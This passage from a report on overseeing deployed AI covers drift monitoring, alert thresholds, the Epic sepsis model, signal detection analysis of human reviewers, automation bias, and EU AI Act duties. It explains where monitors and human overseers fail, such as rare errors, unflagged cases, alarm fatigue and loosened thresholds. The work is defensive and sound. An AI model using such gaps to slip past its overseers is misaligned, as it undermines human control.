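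If four income bands each held 25% of applicants at baseline and now hold 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, the four terms are 0.051, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.034, and the index is 0.105. By convention, credit analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. Small samples can raise the index even when nothing has changed. With ten bands and 100 new cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09, even against a very large baseline.

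An index of 0.105 might mean only that an advertisement attracted better-paid applicants, whom the model may assess well. It is more dangerous when the model gets worse and the index does not rise. If a large employer closes, for example, people with the same incomes and records as before may become much more likely to default. The relation between inputs and correct outputs has then changed, so the model's recommendations get worse, but the index stays near zero because the inputs are the same.

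For this reason, a high index is a poor trigger for automatic retraining. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which includes a checklist for organisations that exchange health data, recommends checking the index monthly and recalibrating or retraining the model when the index crosses a threshold. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option to consider after people have found the cause. This order is safer because retraining on corrupted income data could build the fault into the model.

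### A threshold that did not travel

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

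They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

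Epic disputed the findings, partly over what counted as a case of sepsis and when it began. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers thought Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Later results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external checks of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

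Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had tuned the new version and were using it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site.

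The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differed widely between health systems. It was a score of 14 out of 100 at one and 37 at another. If the first system used the second's threshold, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. Even with locally set thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

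These figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which also removed patients who already had sepsis by then. At one site, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases. The researchers did not test whether the model changed outcomes such as deaths. More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

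### Crossed limits and hidden failures

A hospital can also learn about its thresholds by logging each prediction and, where possible, what happened next. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded such logs for four systems in use. They followed one of these, an early-warning model in an intensive care unit in Bern, for 114 days and 212 patients.

Clinicians in Bern had complained of many alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who later deteriorated as in patients who stayed stable, so the unit stopped notifying physicians of them.

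The log also showed that the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under two hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody could have seen this failure at the bedside. The model apparently used recent testing as a sign that clinicians were worried, so a patient could stay well below the alarm threshold because nobody had tested her. Earlier checks on stored data had suggested that this effect was minor, but they had excluded times when measurements were missing.

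In the same unit, Noori and colleagues used a cumulative sum to track the gap in the model's accuracy between men and women over successive 18-day periods. The sum reached 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell back. The spike probably reflected no lasting problem, and they attribute it to small numbers of patients in some periods. Someone still had to check, because a real change would have started the same way.

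An average can also stay within its limit while the system fails a small group. At a New York health system, a model predicted which of 791,319 patients would miss their appointments. It predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of its predictions, so the error shifted the overall rate by about 0.02 percentage points. No sensible limit on the overall rate would detect that shift, but a separate count for evening appointments would reveal the error.

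Hospitals can monitor a model without knowing the right answers, though the results are harder to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial X-ray products at two British hospital trusts, using 898 and 564 past images. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, they compared how often the software reported it with the rate expected from the patients' age and sex. They used a cumulative sum to test whether the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. To set each alarm limit, they simulated 5,000 runs of a stable system and chose the value that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

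Four findings crossed a limit, three in one product and one in the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because with a 5% false alarm rate per chart, 20 charts would give one false alarm on average. The results come from only one trust because the platform kept raw data for 30 days, and the other trust's data was gone by the time the researchers tried to extract it. A deployer that wants to investigate an alarm, or check its thresholds later, has to keep its records for longer.

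### Alert levels and who may change them

Crossing a threshold achieves nothing if, as with Knight Capital's $2 million limit, no action follows from it. The monitoring framework that Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe is in use at Stanford Health Care and avoids this gap. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act when it changes, and what they should do. The lender's plan could have three levels:

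| Level | Trigger | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Stability index above 0.1, or a running total of 3 | Data analyst | Looks for a cause within two days |
| Warning | Ten errors in one audit, or a running total of 5 | Senior credit officer | Holds large loans the same day, doubles the audit and looks for a pattern in the errors |
| Stop | 15 errors in one audit, or one confirmed case of severe harm | Head of lending operations | Moves the work to the fallback |

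At the baseline error rate, a day would almost never reach 15 errors by chance, but at a 10% error rate about nine days in ten would. The table includes a single case of severe harm because an error rate gives the same weight to a family losing its home and a borrower getting a slightly smaller loan. These levels work only if staff take them seriously, which is less likely if most alerts are false.

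Stopping a system needs extra care when the system is itself a safeguard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers an AI "judge" that checks the output of another medical system and may block it. The paper proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge as a cumulative sum, and conducting a review in proportion to the risk when the sum crosses its limit. But switching off a judge that has been blocking unsafe outputs could let them through, so the hospital should verify the fallback before releasing the system.

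The staff who handle alerts know best which ones are useless, but they also have a reason to want fewer. The provider has a reason to want its product to look stable. A sensible rule would let either propose a looser threshold, but require approval from someone who neither handles the alerts nor gains from the system's output. Before approving the change, that person would test the new value on past data and record the reason for it. The officer on duty could tighten a threshold alone, since the main risk is more false alarms. Even a small loosening can matter. Raising the lender's limit from ten errors to twelve would end nearly all its false alarms, but would let through about 230 more wrong recommendations each time the error rate doubled.

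## How trained overseers detect failures, and why they miss them

Statistical alarms can show that a system makes more errors than before, but someone still has to find the wrong outputs among the right ones. A person who reviews individual cases can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. If she becomes more suspicious in order to accept fewer wrong outputs, she also rejects more right ones, unless she gets better at telling them apart.

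Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to analyse how overseers detect failures. The theory took its modern form in the early 1950s, in research on how people detect faint stimuli. It separates how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they report one of them.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

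Suppose a reviewer at the invented lender catches 70% of the model's wrong recommendations and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. (In practice a team would share the files, but the arithmetic is the same.) On a day with 2,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, she gets these results:

| | She overrides | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation (40) | 28 hits | 12 misses |
| Sound recommendation (1,960) | 196 false alarms | 1,764 correct acceptances |

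She makes 224 overrides, and only 28 of them, or one in eight, are right. Sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many wrong overrides. She leaves 12 errors in place and adds 196, so the lender ends the day with 208 wrong decisions, compared with 40 if it had followed the model every time.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas for the two things the theory separates. They use the hit rate H, here 28/40 = 0.70, and the false alarm rate F, here 196/1,960 = 0.10:

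d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81

c = −[ z(H) + z(F) ] / 2 = 0.38

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is zero. The formulas assume that every file makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and at zero she can do no better than guess. The criterion, c, marks how suspicious a file must look before she overrides the recommendation. It is zero midway between the two averages and positive when she requires more evidence than that.

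Simple accuracy mixes the two measures. Wixted compares someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% to someone with rates of 98% and 50%. The first scores 84% correct on a balanced test and the second only 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2. At the lender, accuracy is even more misleading. The reviewer judges 90% of the files correctly, while an officer who accepted everything without reading would judge 98% correctly.

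Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. This requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. If the lender hasn't decided whether fairness means treating similar applicants alike or making equally few errors in every district, nobody can say whether an override for unfairness was a hit or a false alarm.

### What a different criterion would do

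With d′ fixed at 1.81, the reviewer can exchange one kind of mistake for the other by changing her criterion:

| Criterion | Errors caught, of 40 | Sound recommendations overturned | Share of overrides that are right | Wrong decisions that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (c = −0.38) | 36 | 588 | 6% | 592 |
| Her own (c = 0.38) | 28 | 196 | 13% | 208 |
| Strict (c = 1.42) | 12 | 20 | 38% | 48 |
| Very strict (c = 2.2) | 4 | 2 | 66% | 38 |

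The very strict criterion gives the fewest wrong decisions she can achieve, only two fewer a day than the model makes alone. To do much better, she needs greater sensitivity. Catching 70% of the errors while overturning only 1% of the sound recommendations would require a d′ of 2.85.

The total counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best criterion also depends on what each outcome costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. For the lender it is

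best c = ln( 1,960 × cost of a false alarm / ( 40 × cost of a miss ) ) / d′

Under this formula, the reviewer's criterion of 0.38 is best if a miss is about 25 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio is implausible for loans, where either mistake ends in a wrong approval or refusal, but quite plausible for a brain scan, where a miss may kill the patient and a false alarm may lead to a second look. The lender could bring its ratio closer to the hospital's by having the reviewer refer doubtful files to a colleague instead of overriding the decisions herself. A false alarm would then take up ten minutes of the colleague's time.

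### Why overseers miss errors

Overseers sometimes miss errors because they lack the evidence to detect them. Suppose a fault in the lender's data feed turns an income of $42,000 into $4,200, and the model recommends refusal. The reviewer's file also shows $4,200, so the refusal looks sound. However hard she concentrates, her d′ for this error is zero until she sees a payslip. In Gaube and colleagues' account, successful error detection likewise depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's abilities and the interventions available to her. Evidence can also arrive too late, as when the borrower's employer returns a call after the refusal letter has gone out. Even when a check is possible, people are more likely to defer to the system when the check is harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

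Attention also falls during long watches. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. Interruptions and heavy caseloads also reduce vigilance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning.

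Signal detection theory helps distinguish between different causes of a falling hit rate. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of errors in the morning and 50% in the late afternoon. If her false alarm rate stays at 10%, her d′ has dropped from 1.81 to 1.28, so she is telling good and bad files apart less well and probably needs a break. If her false alarm rate has also dropped, to 4%, her d′ is still 1.75, so she can tell the files apart almost as well as before but has become more reluctant to object. Rest may not help much if, for instance, she is reluctant because her manager has complained about the number of overrides.

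Trying to check everything can discourage overseers. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in computer science and psychology to oversee a system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops involved only four groups of three and aimed to collect ideas for better screens, not to measure how many errors people caught.

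Rare errors are harder to catch, even for someone who never tires. If half of the lender's recommendations were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 would be zero, and she would catch 82% of the errors. With 2% wrong, the best criterion is the very strict one in the table, and she catches 11%. Her ability to tell wrong recommendations from sound ones is unchanged, but when errors are rare, a suspicious file is more likely to be a sound one that looks odd. Laboratory studies of visual search, including simulated baggage screening, have found that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An experiment in which a third of the AI's outputs are wrong may therefore make oversight look better than it would be in normal operation.

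Alerts are supposed to solve this problem by pointing to the cases where errors are more common, but people can only check so many. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of the lender's files a day, and 20 of the flagged recommendations are wrong. At six minutes a file, checking them all takes 20 hours. An officer with eight hours gets through 80 files and, unless the ones most likely to be wrong come first, sees about eight of the errors. She could instead give each file under two and a half minutes, but she would then miss more of the errors in the files she checks. After weeks in which nine alerts in ten prove false, she may also start dismissing them on sight, which is known as alarm fatigue. Staff who used the updated sepsis model had some reason to do the same, since most of its alerts were false too.

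The monitor also fails to flag 20 wrong recommendations. If the officer assumes that a file without an alert is fine, she will miss those as well.

### Automation bias

Relying on a missing alert in this way is one form of automation bias. The other is accepting a wrong output. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that awareness is a narrow remedy, because the system's design and the workplace also contribute to the bias, and only the deployer controls some of these causes.

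An overseer shows automation bias when she relies on a system more than its accuracy warrants, not whenever she follows it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers a person who must classify cases with help from an imperfect warning system. Her best strategy is to demand less evidence of a problem when the system has given a warning and more when it hasn't. How much she adjusts should depend on how accurate the system is.

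*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much radiologists rely on AI suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

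| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the 12 misleading cases right. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

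The gap in each row overstates the damage done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from correct suggestions raising accuracy on the other cases. The experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without help. *Cognitive reshaping* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. The paper also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which can only refer to odds unless unaided accuracy was below 10%. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were also wrong far more often than a useful product's would be, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

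Doctors who know about the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which one group of doctors received error-free advice from a language model and another received some erroneous advice. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in using such models, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*. The error-free group scored 84.9%, and the erroneous advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter attributes the reduction to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the figure measures the effect of errors in that advice. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether doctors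 would be better off without the model.

Researchers disagree about how much expertise protects people from automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%. According to the paper, this result needs confirmation in a larger group. Dratsch and colleagues found a smaller benefit from experience.

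### Recommendations that shift the criterion

A recommendation can change how people judge evidence without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, another also got an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and the third could explore alternative interpretations. The fifth group had a "hypothesis-driven" design, with tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Everyone judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

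Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was about 1.16 for people working alone, 0.19 lower for those who saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, which made them more prone to false alarms and less prone to misses. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. That group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

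Benk and Miller conclude that designers should help overseers keep a stable, independent criterion. The theory of the two criteria suggests instead that the best user of a warning system should change her criterion according to what the system indicates. Which approach is better depends on the overseer's job. Changing her criterion can improve decisions she makes with the AI's help, but she cannot serve as an independent check on the AI if her criterion follows it.

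The experiment does not show how large the problem would be at work. Participants in every group remained cautious, with criteria above zero, and a hit meant finding a theme, not catching an error by the AI. Knowledge of the task improved d′ but did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude from this that experts are just as susceptible, but that goes beyond their evidence, because they tested members of the public on word puzzles.

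### When people and AI do better together

The lender's reviewer made the model's results worse, which is common in experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which gives the difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

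Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly biased against combinations, because the better of two noisy scores is partly better by chance. That bias alone is unlikely to explain the pattern across different kinds of task.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, people did two tasks using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. They identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved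 alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which resemble most oversight. They gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as text or images, though that gain was not clearly different from zero. The losses may also be shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect.

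A larger analysis of newer systems gives little sign of such a change. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35, though only 171 results allow the second comparison. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. Still, the overall pattern matches the 2024 analysis, even though the two share few studies.

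The experiments may underrate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without telling them the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI tended to do better. They outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.12, whereas without feedback they fell short by 0.17, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those 10 papers could explain the difference.

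This doesn't mean a deployer should drop the overseer whenever the AI is more accurate. An overseer who slightly reduces average accuracy may still be worth having if she reliably catches rare errors that kill people, because average performance gives those errors little weight. But the deployer should measure how the AI performs alone and with the overseer before assuming that she helps.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

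Training seems more promising when it covers the specific ways a system fails. In the trial with AI-trained doctors, general instruction didn't eliminate automation bias, but there was no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a control task. At the lender, an officer who knows that the model misjudges seasonal workers can watch for their applications, but this knowledge doesn't help her catch a type of failure that nobody has seen before.

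Airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A deployer could similarly seed its own stream of cases with known errors, and would then learn much faster what share of errors an overseer catches. Estimating a rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 80 wrong recommendations. The lender would have to audit some 4,000 ordinary files to find that many, but ten seeded errors a day would provide them in eight days. This would also raise the error rate the officer meets from 2% to about 2.5%, and telling her afterwards which seeded errors she missed would give her the feedback that most experiments lacked. The case for seeding in AI oversight rests mainly on this reasoning and on Berger and colleagues' correlations. Seeding measures only how well overseers catch the failures that someone thought to include, and the lender must make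 sure that no seeded error ever reaches an applicant.

Asking overseers to judge a case before they see the output should keep the output from influencing that first judgement. Sánchez considers this good practice for doctors but describes the pattern of reliance behind it as a proposal, not an observed effect. Benk and Miller's hypothesis-driven design withheld the recommendation entirely, which kept the criterion stable but did not make people more accurate. Judging first also takes a lot of work, because the overseer has to do the whole task herself. The lender could therefore limit it to a sample of loans or to the riskiest ones.

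Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but displays vary. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial led by Lahore University of Management Sciences, in which the display combines the model's general accuracy with colour-coded confidence for each case. Confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases people should read. If the lender's 200 least confident recommendations contained 20 of the 40 errors, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 and the best criterion for those files would prevent four or five wrong decisions a day, compared with two if she read all 2,000 files. This optimistically assumes that she can judge the uncertain files as well as the others, when they are probably harder for her too.

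Explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation may help people only once they can find out when it is wrong. In the older studies, combinations with explanations but no feedback fell short of the better performer by 0.31, while those with both were ahead by 0.30, though this advantage is based on only 24 results and could be zero. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had received a misleading answer did no better after seeing the model's reasoning. Benk and Miller's participants moved their criterion furthest when an explanation came with the recommendation. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch nevertheless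 suggested teaching users how a system reasons, showing them its confidence and making them feel accountable, but his experiment tested none of these safeguards.

The largest trial relevant to second readers, Sweden's MASAI trial, tested whether AI could take over some of their work. In the trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. This is strong evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together in screening, but the trial did not measure how often a second person catches an error that the AI and the first reader share.

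At the lender, a second reviewer could read only the 224 files where the first wants to override the recommendation, and the lender would change a decision only if both objected. If the two were equally good and made independent mistakes, they would catch about 20 of the 40 errors and overturn about 20 sound recommendations. The lender would still make 40 wrong decisions, the same as with no reviewers. However, a single reviewer who overturned that few sound recommendations would catch only 12 errors. Real reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. Even if the lender hid the first verdict from the second reviewer, both would probably accept the refusal if both files showed an income of $4,200.

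## Legal duties, authority and time: whether the overseer can act

An overseer who spots a wrong output can correct it only if she has a working control, permission to use it and enough time. She can seldom arrange these herself. The EU's AI Act makes the provider and the deployer partly responsible for them, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

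### What the AI Act requires

The provider's duty concerns design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system well enough to notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. The provider can build support for these abilities into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

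All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers should catch. The reviewer who raised the invented lender's wrong decisions from 40 a day to 208 might have had everything on the list. The part about automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a regulator would struggle to prove the bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been.

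Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

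Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty gives an overseer a legal argument against a manager who wants to keep the system running.

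Article 26 lets the deployer decide the details, such as how many cases each member of staff handles. A bank or other regulated financial institution can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, so the Act may change little about the way many lenders monitor their models. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened a broader duty to train staff but left in place Article 26's requirement for competent overseers. The amended duty requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

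After a sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, according to Springlex's *Article 72* (2024). It must also report serious incidents as soon as it has established that the system probably caused them. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days, or ten if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements and serious disruptions of critical infrastructure.

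These periods start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors badly may never learn of an incident it should report. The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Stopping the system is safer in this respect than repairing it hastily, because it leaves the evidence intact.

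### When the duties begin

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as credit, hiring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
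| High-risk systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. It covers every copy of a type and model that was on the market before the start date, including copies sold afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. It applies to "operators", which under the Act include deployers. A private lender using a credit model that first went on sale in 2025 might therefore never have to comply with Article 26. This could depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

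The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records them as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. Their practical effect is unclear, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk start only in December 2027 or August 2028.

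Companies also lack detailed instructions. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission was pressing for these "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The standard on transparency and human oversight was still a draft in March 2026, when Serbia's standards institute listed it as a newly approved national project (ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229-3*, 2026). A related draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national bodies for comment that May.

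To save time, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight standard takes this route, a weakness spotted during the consultation could remain in the first edition.

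The Commission's guidance is also late or still to come. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Articles 14 and 26, and sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring plans. Guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025, but the draft announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did not appear until 26 September. One stated aim of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns across systems.

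### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

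Because of the word "solely", the lender could have an officer sign every refusal and claim that a person had decided. European data protection authorities reject this, saying the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS, which does not offer its paper as a legal interpretation, suggests that the deployer should presume a decision is automated where staff rely heavily on recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that Durham police in England deployed in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers formally decided what happened to each suspect but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

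The Court of Justice of the EU reached a similar conclusion in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have faced a bank that could not explain the score and an agency that could explain it but denied having made the decision.

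The judgment does not define "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But, as with the Spanish police and VioGén, a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show whether staff make the decisions themselves.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments but not private companies, specifies who makes the decision, while Article 14 concerns what an overseer must be able to do. Before using a system, a department must assess its likely effects on people, and the result determines which of four levels applies. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. From the second level upwards, the department must also have qualified experts review the system and publish at least a summary of their review before launch. Neither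 the directive nor Article 14 requires a department or company to show that the person catches errors.

### From noticing to correcting

Suppose the lender's officer finds three refused applications in one morning where the payslip shows ten times the income on file. She has noticed a fault, but several conditions must be met before she corrects it.

The overseer first has to understand what is happening. She should override the system three times if there are three typing errors, but stop it if its data feed is broken. People can misjudge a situation even when the evidence is in front of them. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

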